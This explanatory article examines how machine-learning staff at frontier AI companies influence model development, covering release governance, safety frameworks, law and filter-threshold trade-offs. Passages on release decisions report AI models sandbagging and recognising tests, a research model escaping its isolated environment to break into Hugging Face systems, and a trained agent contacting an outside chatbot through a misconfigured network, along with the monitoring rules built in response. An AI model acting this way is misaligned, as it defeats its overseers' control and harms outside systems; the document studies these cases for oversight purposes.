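# Machine-learning jobs in AI companies as a way to influence AI development

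## Machine-learning jobs in AI companies and the forms their influence can take

In machine learning, a computer learns a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. AI companies employ engineers and scientists to do this work, and many take the job because the pay is good and the problems are interesting. Some take it because they believe AI could do enormous harm and hope to make it safer from inside. They usually have in mind a frontier AI company, one that develops the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

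80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their time and money, discusses the idea at length in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023). The original review, published in June 2023, listed the chance to shape a company's approach to governance among the advantages of such a job. The organisation decided to revise it in May 2024 because events since then had made its staff more concerned about working at these companies. The revised version, dated August 2024, advises that wanting to influence a company's culture or decisions "probably shouldn't be a big reason" to join, though it still recommends some of the jobs on other grounds.

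### The jobs, from data to deployment

An applied ML practitioner is an engineer or scientist who trains, adapts, tests or deploys machine-learning models for a company's products and does not hold a formal safety or policy post. OpenAI's *Machine Learning Engineer, API Multicloud* advertises such a job. The engineer helps business customers adapt OpenAI's models inside Amazon's cloud service by finding out what a customer wants the model to do, working on the training data, running experiments to check whether training had the intended result, and fixing the system when it did not. OpenAI also asks for someone who will push back when a customer requests the wrong experiment, but this disagreement is about what will make the product work.

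A research scientist has more say over the research question. In its job listing *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Post-Training*, OpenAI asks for someone who will "own and pursue a research agenda" to make its models more capable. A safety researcher is a technical employee assigned to find or reduce harmful model behaviour.

All of them work on the same model as it passes through a series of stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review for policymakers, distinguishes six. First, teams collect and clean the data, removing duplicates and filtering out some harmful content. The second stage is pre-training, when the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model with broad knowledge but little refinement. Research scientists work on larger models and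 better designs at this stage. Safety researchers work at both stages. For example, the tasks in OpenAI's *Researcher, Pretraining Safety* role include choosing data that lowers later risk and testing early versions of a model for unsafe behaviour, without waiting for a full-scale training run.

The third stage is post-training, where developers refine the base model by training it on narrower data (fine-tuning) or by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones (reinforcement learning). They alternate training with evaluations, which are structured tests of a model's abilities or behaviour. All three jobs contribute to this stage. For example, an applied practitioner may fine-tune a model for a bank while a research scientist works on the training method and a safety researcher checks whether either change has made the model easier to misuse.

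Developers then build the model into a usable system, adding an interface, web access and perhaps a filter that blocks dangerous requests. Next they deploy it to the public, to paying customers or only to their own staff, then monitor and update it. Safety work continues through these later stages, some of it in product teams. OpenAI's *Software Engineer, API Safety* works on tools that help outside developers understand safety problems and apply safeguards, work that the company describes as critical to its model launches. OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* studies real incidents involving AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by taking actions on their own) and turns them into new tests and training data, which sends the work back to the third stage.

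Job titles are therefore a poor guide to who does what. OpenAI uses a single advert to hire research engineers and research scientists for post-training, and it tells applicants for the agent safety job that they don't need previous safety experience. Anthropic's recruitment page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, says that engineers do a lot of research, researchers do a lot of engineering, and an engineer will have "as much input into Anthropic's direction as anyone else". The first two claims are easy to believe, but the third is a promise to applicants and would need evidence from actual decisions.

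Safety researchers and applied practitioners have different mandates, and this matters a great deal for their influence. A safety researcher can spend a week documenting a dangerous behaviour as part of the job, while an applied practitioner has to take that week from scheduled product work. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in many kinds of companies. In the earlier studies, tests for unfair treatment of particular groups mostly depended on a motivated individual or followed a public embarrassment, and some developers found bias by chance. Studies since 2023 more often describe specialised posts and regular procedures. Yet companies still tend to put their engineers on core model development first, and people who take on responsible-AI work (which covers fairness, privacy, safety and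 the like) often do so beyond their formal role.

### Forms of influence

The least visible way to influence AI development is to do the technical work differently. Engineers working from a loose brief often decide which examples go into a training set, what a test will measure and which failure the team fixes first. Their discretion is roughly limited to the tasks they are assigned. In Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a commentary from early 2025, a venture capitalist who invests in AI argued that technical staff can shape the technology in "a thousand subtle ways", but conceded that there may be no employee who could stop a model's release alone.

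Beyond that point somebody else decides, and the employee can try to give that person evidence. The most important case is the release decision, the company's choice to launch, delay, restrict or cancel a model. For some staff, producing such evidence is part of the job. OpenAI, for example, wants its *Researcher, Misalignment Research* to produce realistic demonstrations of how AI systems can go wrong. Others have to raise their evidence in a memo or an awkward meeting. Evidence of possible harm may not be enough. More than 120 of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed found that responsible-AI work was a lower priority than other AI development. The arguments that practitioners reported using with their leaders appealed to the company's own interests: the work need not take much effort, customers want it, it protects profit and reputation in the long run, or a regulator will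 require it. Several studies warn that appealing to profit tends to bring surface compliance and little real change.

Staff have bargaining power when losing their work would hurt the company more than granting a concession. A few people have a lot of this power. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reported pay packages in the hundreds of millions of dollars for the most sought-after researchers, who can find another employer whenever they like. An ordinary applied engineer has less power, because a company that can fill the post again has much less reason to concede unless many colleagues make the same demand together.

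Finally, an employee can raise a concern outside the company or resign. In 2024 several current and former employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites the letter in its discussion of legal protection for whistleblowers. Disclosure can involve people who have powers the employee lacks, such as regulators. An employee who resigns withdraws their labour, but communicates the concern only if they explain why they left.

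The economist Albert Hirschman supplied the usual vocabulary for these choices in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Members of an organisation in decline can leave (exit), or stay and try to change it through complaint, proposal or protest (voice). A believable threat to leave adds weight to a complaint, but easy exit can strip an organisation of its critics, because the people who mind most tend to go first. Hirschman had seen something like this in Nigeria, where customers who might have fought for better railways sent their goods by lorry instead. Loyalty keeps some critics from leaving and gives voice more time to work. In an AI company, bargaining is voice backed by the possibility of exit, and a public letter of resignation combines the two. An engineer who quietly improves a training set uses neither, since they stay and don't ask anyone for anything.

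### Judging a claim of influence

Employees, executives and journalists all make claims about who changed a company's decision, and many of them have a stake in the answer. It helps to check first who acted, because "employees" can include both a famous scientist whom the chief executive listens to and an engineer six months into the job, and success for one is weak evidence about the other. It also helps to know exactly what the person asked for, because a specific request can be compared with the outcome, whereas a general expression of worry fits almost anything the company does next. The remaining checks are whether the decision changed afterwards, which requires knowing the earlier plan, and what else could explain the change.

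In an invented case, a company sells a homework chatbot for teenagers and plans to launch a new version on 1 June. On 10 May Dana, an applied ML engineer, runs 200 test conversations about emotional distress. The new model gives dangerous advice in six of them; the old model gave it in none. Dana asks the product manager for a six-week delay and retraining. On 17 May the company moves the launch to 15 June and adds a filter that blocks this kind of advice. Dana's friends say she stopped an unsafe launch.

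Dana is one engineer with no authority over the launch. She asked for a six-week delay and retraining, and she got a two-week delay and a filter. Both changes came after her request, but suppose that new servers were running late and that the manager had already warned a supplier on 8 May that the date would slip. Then Dana probably had nothing to do with the delay. Late servers wouldn't explain the filter, but a newspaper story about a rival's chatbot, published on 14 May, might. If the company's records show that a colleague started on the filter on 12 May, the story cannot have been the cause, and Dana's test becomes the best explanation. However, the company had also scheduled a safety review for 20 May, which might well have caught the same problem. It is fair to conclude that Dana had a real effect, but a smaller one than her friends claimed. She got a filter built, perhaps only a week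 or two sooner than it would have been otherwise, and her part in the delay is doubtful.

Outsiders rarely see dated records like these. Curi reported that researchers and other employees at OpenAI say they helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with lawmakers in several states. A company spokesperson acknowledged a lot of internal debate but said that the state of the technology ultimately drives OpenAI's positions. People close to the AI companies added that executives had also adapted to a growing political backlash. All three accounts could be true, and none of them provides a way to tell how much each factor contributed.

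### Why the evidence is skewed

An engineer who tries to persuade a manager to drop a risky dataset will normally never mention it outside the company, whether or not the manager agrees. OpenAI lists keeping non-public information confidential among an engineer's duties, and does the same in its adverts for researchers. Hidden successes make staff influence look smaller than it is and hidden failures make it look larger, and outsiders can't tell which are more common.

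Some objections never reach a manager. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025) is a survey of people who work in software generally. Among those who had ethical issues in their own software, 30 of the 121 who answered said they rarely or never felt able to intervene when such issues arose, and 23 of 122 said they rarely or never gave their views to more senior colleagues. A company's staff may therefore have objections even if none are recorded.

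According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, most of what the public knows about AI developers' practices comes from what the developers choose to disclose. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) points out that developers may be reluctant to publish details that would reveal inadequate internal processes. Outsiders know least about models that a company uses only internally, and they may not know that there was anything to object to.

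Journalists fill part of the gap, and they report open conflict because that is when people talk to them. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, which is a lot for a story of this kind. The sources are good evidence that some employees are alarmed, but much weaker evidence of how common that alarm is among the staff who did not speak. Even when a conflict is well documented, its cause can remain unclear. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three workers who say it punished them for being outspoken about safety. The company says it fired them for mishandling sensitive information.

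Academic research focuses more on everyday work in ordinary companies, but much of it relies on interviews. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews, with 27 participants on average. Interviews are a good way to learn what practitioners believe happened in their company, but not what would have happened if they had kept quiet. Only three of the studies used contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe and question people as they work, and only two included a controlled experiment.

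## Who decides whether a model is released

Outsiders hear little of the arguments inside an AI company, but they can often read its formal procedure for releasing a model. Companies set this out in a safety framework, a published set of rules on which risks to test for and what safeguards each level of risk requires. Twelve companies published one after a summit on AI safety in Seoul in 2024, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria to find out what the companies had committed to do. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists features that many of these documents share, including conditions for halting development, thorough testing, internal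 and external oversight, and a process for updating the rules.

The frameworks deal with extreme harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "severe harm", meaning thousands of people killed or badly injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Anthropic also limits its framework to catastrophic risks and handles other problems under separate policies. Neither document would help Dana, the invented engineer whose homework chatbot gave dangerous advice to distressed teenagers. Her 200 test conversations would go to a product manager, and the group that advises on bioweapons would probably never see them. Most failures that an applied practitioner meets at work are of this smaller kind, so the procedures below don't cover them.

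### From the test to the boardroom

At OpenAI, technical teams run the evaluations and report on what the model can do and how well its safeguards work. These reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, according to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). This group of leaders from different parts of the company recommends which safeguards a model needs, and the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

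Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in-house experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report. The company then asks staff, and usually some outsiders, to look for weak methods and missing evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, receive the report and the feedback and decide whether the assessment is good enough and what the company will do next. Afterwards they send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the management that appoints some of Anthropic's directors.

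Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves individual development and deployment decisions. The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, whether or not it has a launch coming. When it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it publishes a separate analysis.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the evidence | Technical teams that run the tests | In-house subject experts |
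| Advises | Safety Advisory Group | Staff and usually some outside experts, through feedback |
| Decides | OpenAI's leadership | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Can overrule or block | The board | The board and the Trust, whose approval the company needs when its case depends heavily on the risks that other developers already create |
| Ordinary employee's vote on a release | None | None |
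| Ordinary employee's veto on a release | None | None |
| Ordinary employee's right to a hearing | Can propose that the company disclose a safety incident | Can report a suspected breach of the policy, which the company must investigate |

Anthropic's staff can report a suspected breach of the company's own rules anonymously, and they can choose a recipient who does not work under the Responsible Scaling Officer. The company promises to investigate promptly, document what it finds and protect the reporter from retaliation. The board gets quarterly updates on the reports, including those that turned out to be wrong. But this process only covers breaches of the rules. An engineer who thinks Anthropic has followed every rule and is still about to make a terrible mistake can only give feedback on the draft report. That feedback will reach the chief executive and the board, but neither has to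 answer it.

Under the 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the developers of a model that reaches a dangerous level of ability write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google generally releases the model only after a corporate governance body has judged the case adequate. Microsoft's 2025 framework leaves the final decision to the executives who run its AI governance programme, or to their delegates. None of the frameworks that Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI published in 2025 gives ordinary staff a vote on a release.

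### One test result on its way up

An employee without a vote can still have a large effect on what the voters read. In early August 2026, for example, internal tests showed that OpenAI's Astra model had become much better at writing software and attacking computer systems. Based on these results and the opinions of experts, OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber ability in its framework. The company announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

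A model reaches the Critical level if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. Testers can't let the model attack a working power station, so they need stand-ins. They have to choose those systems, decide how many count as "many", and judge whether they are hardened enough, because badly defended servers would make an ordinary model look very dangerous.

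The testers then decide how hard to try. A model that fails on its first attempt may succeed with better tools, more time or more attempts. Suppose it breaks into a system in 10% of its attempts. If ten attempts are independent and the testers can recognise a success, the chance of at least one break-in is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. One team could therefore report a 10% success rate and another 65% for the same model on the same target, and both would be correct. The higher figure applies to an attacker who has time to make ten attempts.

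In October 2024, Anthropic admitted in its log of policy changes that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as generating several answers and picking the best, or having the model reason step by step (Anthropic, 2026). The company thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models, but it began tracking such gaps. An engineer who noticed the omission could have fixed it without asking permission, which would have changed the evidence that decision-makers saw.

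A model may also make its own test results misleading. OpenAI's framework includes "sandbagging", where a model performs differently in an evaluation than it would in real use. Testers can look for a way around the problem or assume that the model's true ability is at the top of the plausible range. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) also covers models that recognise when someone is testing them. The company therefore uses fixed tests, monitoring of real behaviour, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour.

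Experts then have to judge whether the test result meets the threshold, because the result is a number and the threshold is a sentence with words like "many" and "hardened". They also have to decide where to put the burden of proof, since "we can't rule it out" and "we haven't shown it" can describe the same results but lead to very different safeguards. Anthropic had similar trouble in February 2026, when it determined that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

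The write-up is the last thing the testers control, and executives with only an hour to spare will remember its first paragraph. If a model broke into three of twenty systems, the summary could start with the 85% failure rate or with the fact that no earlier model had broken into any of the three.

Most of the people who make these judgements are safety researchers or evaluation specialists. An applied practitioner is more likely to contribute in smaller ways, such as building the tools the model uses during a test or pointing out that customers use the product in a way the test doesn't cover.

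Management then decides what to do with the result. Under the framework, OpenAI should halt further development of a model with Critical cyber ability until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. Eleven days after the announcement, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that some Astra training and testing was running under new, stricter security requirements. Much of the other work on Astra was still on hold, as was the largest planned training run of its kind. Whether this complies with the halt rule depends on whether "may have reached Critical" triggers the rule and whether the new requirements meet a Critical standard. The testers had no authority to decide either question.

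OpenAI cited both the test result and a July break-in as reasons for the slowdown. During a cybersecurity evaluation, an OpenAI research model had escaped its isolated environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI began pausing some research work immediately after the break-in, before it reached its conclusion about Astra.

### A new power to stop work at OpenAI

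The break-in led OpenAI to ask for more evidence, and to do so earlier. In August the company said it now required stronger evidence of alignment (that a model behaves as its developers intend) throughout training. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It described full safety cases, like those used in aviation and nuclear power, as a goal to build towards.

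OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post of 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the post, explains that the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust alignment to prevent harm. Before employees can use a model in their normal work, it must pass tests of its alignment and of how easily people can monitor it. A public release requires further evaluations, and outside testers carry out some of these for the most capable models. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or hold back the release.

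Under the monitoring rules that OpenAI described in August, a likely breach of a critical security boundary triggers an urgent alert to the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, without having to persuade an executive first. This is the closest that the company's published rules come to giving people below the leadership a veto, although it applies to work in progress and not to launches.

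On 20 September an AI agent that OpenAI was training exploited a badly configured part of the network to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞, citing OpenAI's own report, says the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to look at it three minutes later. The work stopped about two and a half hours after that, which is slow by the standard of the August rule. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable model until 1 October while it looked for the cause and added two independent barriers. Staff could stop one job on their own, but an eleven-day pause on the company's most important model is a decision for management.

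### How management changes the rules

An employee can try to hold a company to its framework, but management can rewrite it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer both apply the policy and propose changes to it. The board approves the changes after consulting the Trust.

Some changes are harmless, or even sensible. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, because the short deadline had pushed its teams to test often rather than thoroughly. The people running the tests probably wanted this change, though the company doesn't say who suggested it.

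The February 2026 change was much bigger. Anthropic's original policy defined levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards that each required. The company had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. The new policy drops this unconditional promise. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

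Anthropic's reason is that the danger to the world depends on every developer. If a careful company stops and the others carry on, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It replaced the old promise with the Risk Reports and a public list of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments". It also promised to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures and its own are worse.

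These two conditions leave a large gap. When several companies are close together and at least one is careless, neither promise to delay applies, and this is when commercial pressure is strongest. Anthropic partly addresses this by requiring both the board and the Trust to approve the Risk Report if the company justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the risks that other developers already create. This involves more people in the decision, but they can still let the company go ahead.

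The old promise may have bound Anthropic less tightly than readers thought. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account from inside the company, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if its competitors made no similar commitments. The version in force just before the rewrite, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025, also allowed some flexibility. If the company could not immediately put the next level of safeguards in place, it promised to reduce the risk to acceptable levels in the meantime.

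Still, the old wording helped worried employees, because they could point to a missing safeguard that the policy required and report a breach. Now they will often have to argue that a model's risks outweigh its benefits, and the policy leaves that judgement to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. In exchange, at least 200 employees receive the complete Risk Reports, and everyone with regular security clearance receives a version with minimal redactions. Until July 2026, the complete version was meant for all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic narrowed the group because some of the information was highly sensitive and the company was growing.

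A company that has dropped a promise to pause can still choose to pause. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause development whenever it thought this appropriate. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei presents the company's recent measures as voluntary and still considers a halt to AI development itself neither feasible nor desirable. A voluntary pause may protect the public as well as a compulsory one while it lasts. But the management that chose it can also end it, and an employee who disagreed with the timing would have no rule violation to report.

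### What the law adds

Laws now limit this freedom somewhat. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53, has required large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to a million dollars for a violation. A company can still weaken its framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. GovAI notes that the companies' own frameworks were a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European rules.

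The EU AI Act requires companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce serious risks. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. A company that signs the code's safety chapter agrees to write a framework and give it to the EU's AI Office, but does not have to publish all of it. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined.

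A company's best-known safety document is not necessarily the one that is legally binding under these laws. In May 2026 OpenAI announced a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets the Californian and European requirements (OpenAI, 2026). The Preparedness Framework remains the company's own approach, goes beyond the law in places and may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic also addresses legal requirements in separate documents. An employee who suspects a violation needs to know which document contains the rule, because breaking a company policy and breaking the law have different consequences, including for whistleblower protection.

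SB 53 also covers models that a company uses only internally. A developer must describe how it manages catastrophic risks from such use and regularly send the state a summary of its assessments. The companies' own rules vary. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical level. At the lower High level, it requires safeguards against a misbehaving model before large-scale internal use only if the model reached that level in cyber ability. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, criticised this narrow trigger and concluded that the framework wasn't much of a commitment. In November 2026, OpenAI described a broader practice of testing frontier models before internal deployment and monitoring all of their internal use. There is good reason for this, because models deployed internally can reach the company's source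 code and internal messages.

Anthropic's Risk Reports cover an internal model if it could pose significantly greater risks than the models in earlier reports, either by undermining its developers or by automating research. The company must publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of these kinds than any model it has publicly analysed. It can start using the model before it publishes, and until then almost the only people who know enough to object are the employees working with the model.

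## Influence through the technical work itself

Engineers make hundreds of small decisions about a model before a Risk Report reaches anyone senior. They choose which training documents to keep, write the instructions that human graders follow, and set the score above which a filter blocks a request. Executives never see most of these decisions. People who hope to make AI safer as ordinary engineers often have this kind of work in mind, because it requires neither seniority nor confrontation.

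### What needs permission

Companies rarely publish rules about which technical choices an engineer can make alone, and practice varies between teams. As a rough guide, an engineer needs someone's approval for a choice that burdens another team or that customers would notice.

| Part of the work | What an applied practitioner can usually settle | What usually needs approval |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Removing duplicates and plainly abusive examples from the data for one task | Dropping a large source, especially one the company paid for |
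| Behaviour that training rewards | Examples and wording in the graders' instructions | The policy on what the model should refuse |
| Evaluation design | Adding test cases, breaking results down by type of user | Making a test a condition of launch |
| Monitoring | Counting a new kind of error, adding an alert for the team | Reading customers' conversations or storing them for longer |
| Default settings | Defaults in internal tools, a first proposal for the product | Defaults that affect price, speed or refusals |
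| Staged rollout (1% of users, then 10%, then everyone) | Pausing when errors pass an agreed limit | The limit, the dates and the launch itself |

Adding a few test cases can expose a fault in the whole product, and this kind of work seldom needs an executive's approval. For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues interviewed someone whose team built image-captioning software. The team discussed what might go wrong and designed its test set to catch it. They found that the software often labelled women doctors as nurses, and traced the error to an imbalance in the training data.

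Changing what the training rewards usually involves more people. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how the company's Safeguards team, which looks for misuse, works with the staff who fine-tune the model. When a test turns up harmful answers, the two teams may change the reward model (a model that scores answers during training) or the system prompt (standing instructions to a model already in use). Anthropic also consulted ThroughLine, which specialises in online crisis support, about conversations on self-harm. The training team used the advice to make Claude's answers more nuanced, so that it wouldn't simply refuse to talk.

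The same team's tests can change a product before its launch. While evaluating a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, Anthropic found that the tool could help people produce and spread spam. Before the launch, it built new detection methods and made it possible to switch the tool off for suspicious accounts. Technical evidence clearly led to a safeguard here, but it came from a team whose job is to find such problems, and Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone resisted the changes.

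### One threshold, with numbers

Dana, the invented engineer from earlier, got a filter added to a homework chatbot. Suppose the chatbot receives a million requests a day, and 1,000 of them are harmful. The filter scores each request from 0 to 1 and blocks those that score above a threshold. Dana tries three thresholds.

| Threshold | Harmful requests blocked | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests wrongly blocked |
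|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 600 | 400 | 999 |
| 0.7 | 780 | 220 | 9,990 |
| 0.5 | 900 | 100 | 49,950 |

At 0.7, the filter catches 78% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones. There are 999,000 harmless requests, so that 1% makes up about 93% of everything the filter blocks.

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 stops 180 more harmful requests but wrongly blocks 8,991 more harmless ones, or about 50 for each harmful request stopped. Lowering it further to 0.5 blocks about 333 harmless requests for each additional harmful one stopped. The change to 0.7 is therefore worth making only if missing a harmful request is at least 50 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. Blocking 50 harmless requests is probably too many to prevent one copied essay, but even 333 seems acceptable to prevent someone from getting instructions for suicide. An engineer who sets the threshold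 to 0.7 has judged, perhaps without noticing, how bad these harms are compared with blocking harmless requests.

The answer also depends on how common the harm is. If 10,000 of the million requests were harmful and the filter were equally accurate, the first step would wrongly block only about five requests for each harm it prevented. A threshold that works well for one group of customers can therefore be a poor default for another.

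The accuracy figure in the middle row comes from a real system. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic has used since June 2026. After Claude answers, the system adds a short instruction asking it to assess the conversation. Claude reports whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a person should review it. With a false-positive rate of 1%, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had labeled potentially harmful. The 78% therefore measures agreement with another AI system, and harms that both systems miss don't lower it.

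Self-assessment also ranks conversations for human review. If Dana's filter sent its 10,770 daily hits to people who spent three minutes on each, the company would need about 67 reviewers working eight-hour days. Ranking makes that load more manageable. At the same false-positive rate, Zhang and colleagues caught 94% of the conversations that the stronger classifier marked as high priority.

Dana can also leave the threshold alone and improve the filter. Suppose she adds better training examples, and the filter then catches 88% of harmful requests while still wrongly blocking 1% of harmless ones. This stops another 100 harmful requests a day. An engineer has the most freedom in work like this, because nobody else has to give anything up. Lowering the threshold would have annoyed thousands of teenagers, so she would have had to argue for it with the product manager.

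A milder response can also make a low classifier threshold easier to accept. When a classifier flags a possible attempt to generate spam or malware, Anthropic can add instructions that steer Claude's answer, and it stops the answer completely only in a narrow set of cases. A company can set a low threshold for steering and a high one for blocking.

The engineer who picks the first threshold may not control it for long. Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, an older description of its enforcement work, mentions thresholds that the company continually refines and a dedicated team that regularly audits the classifiers. This is good practice, but it means a later reviewer who disagrees with the engineer's careful setting can change it.

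### Who notices a problem and who can fix it

Several of the best-known studies of practitioners predate ChatGPT, and many are about fairness, so they don't show what work at a frontier AI company is like in 2026. Holstein and colleagues interviewed 35 people from 25 product teams at ten major companies, then surveyed 267 people who worked on machine-learning products. Their sample included product managers and designers as well as engineers.

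Academic researchers at the time mostly treated the training data as fixed and tried to correct the model, while practitioners tended to start with the data. Of the survey respondents whose teams had tried to fix a fairness problem, 73% said their team had collected more training data, the most common approach. But many teams had no process for deciding what to collect. One data scientist said of new data, "If it is available to us, we ingest it." An engineer on such a team could improve the product a good deal just by looking at the data before using it.

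Freedom to fix a problem doesn't help developers much if they don't know how. Customers told one team that its image software misidentified major celebrities from some countries. Adding more pictures was harder than it sounded, because a developer who noticed that there were too few pictures of a Taiwanese celebrity wouldn't have known what the person looked like.

Time for fairness work was also scarce. Only 21% of survey respondents said their team gave fairness at least a lot of priority, and 36% said it gave none. Interviewees often did the work on their own initiative and in their own time, mostly without reward. Several wanted better ways to convince colleagues that a problem existed. A manager on a translation product wished for an oracle that could supply a hundred examples of the same failure, because it would then be "much easier internally" to get people to solve it.

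Holstein and colleagues sought out teams whose products had attracted bad press, so their interviewees may have cared more about fairness than most. This makes the obstacles more striking, since even motivated people met them. The survey spread through personal contacts and social media, so its percentages describe the people who answered rather than the industry.

For *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020), Madaio, Stark and colleagues worked with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies to design a fairness checklist. They found that fairness work often depended on individual advocates, and that a checklist could give those people some organisational backing. Pointing to an unfinished step is easier than telling colleagues that they are being careless.

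*Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) examined the wider organisation through interviews with 26 practitioners. According to Hopkins and Booth's summary in *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech* (2021), people at large companies commonly dealt with weak accountability and with decisions made only in response to outside pressure. Practitioners also worried that their companies would adopt misleading metrics.

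Hopkins and Booth interviewed 17 people at startups, non-technology companies, a city government and an investment firm. They concluded that individuals in smaller organisations generally have more power to decide but fewer resources and less developed ways to test for bias. The best-resourced company in the study trained the same model several times and deployed the best version, which a startup that worked with videos of dogs couldn't afford to do. The finding about individual power needs some caution because most interviewees were executives or managers, and only two, a data engineer and a senior data scientist, had titles like those of applied practitioners.

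For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 people at six companies who assessed the social and ethical risks of machine learning. Only two were engineers. The researchers asked them about methods from safety engineering, including failure mode and effects analysis, which engineers have used on space shuttles and nuclear plants. In this method, a team lists the ways each part of a system could fail, scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the three scores to get a priority. For example, dangerous advice scored at 9, 3 and 8 would have a priority of 216, while a common but harmless formatting error scored at 2, 9 and 1 would have a priority of 18.

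An engineer could do this alone in an afternoon, and the result would make a problem much harder to dismiss as a vague worry. Rismani and colleagues found that such methods could give risk assessment a useful structure but would be difficult to fit into the industry's fast-paced culture. Even after the failures are scored, someone still needs time to address the highest-ranked one.

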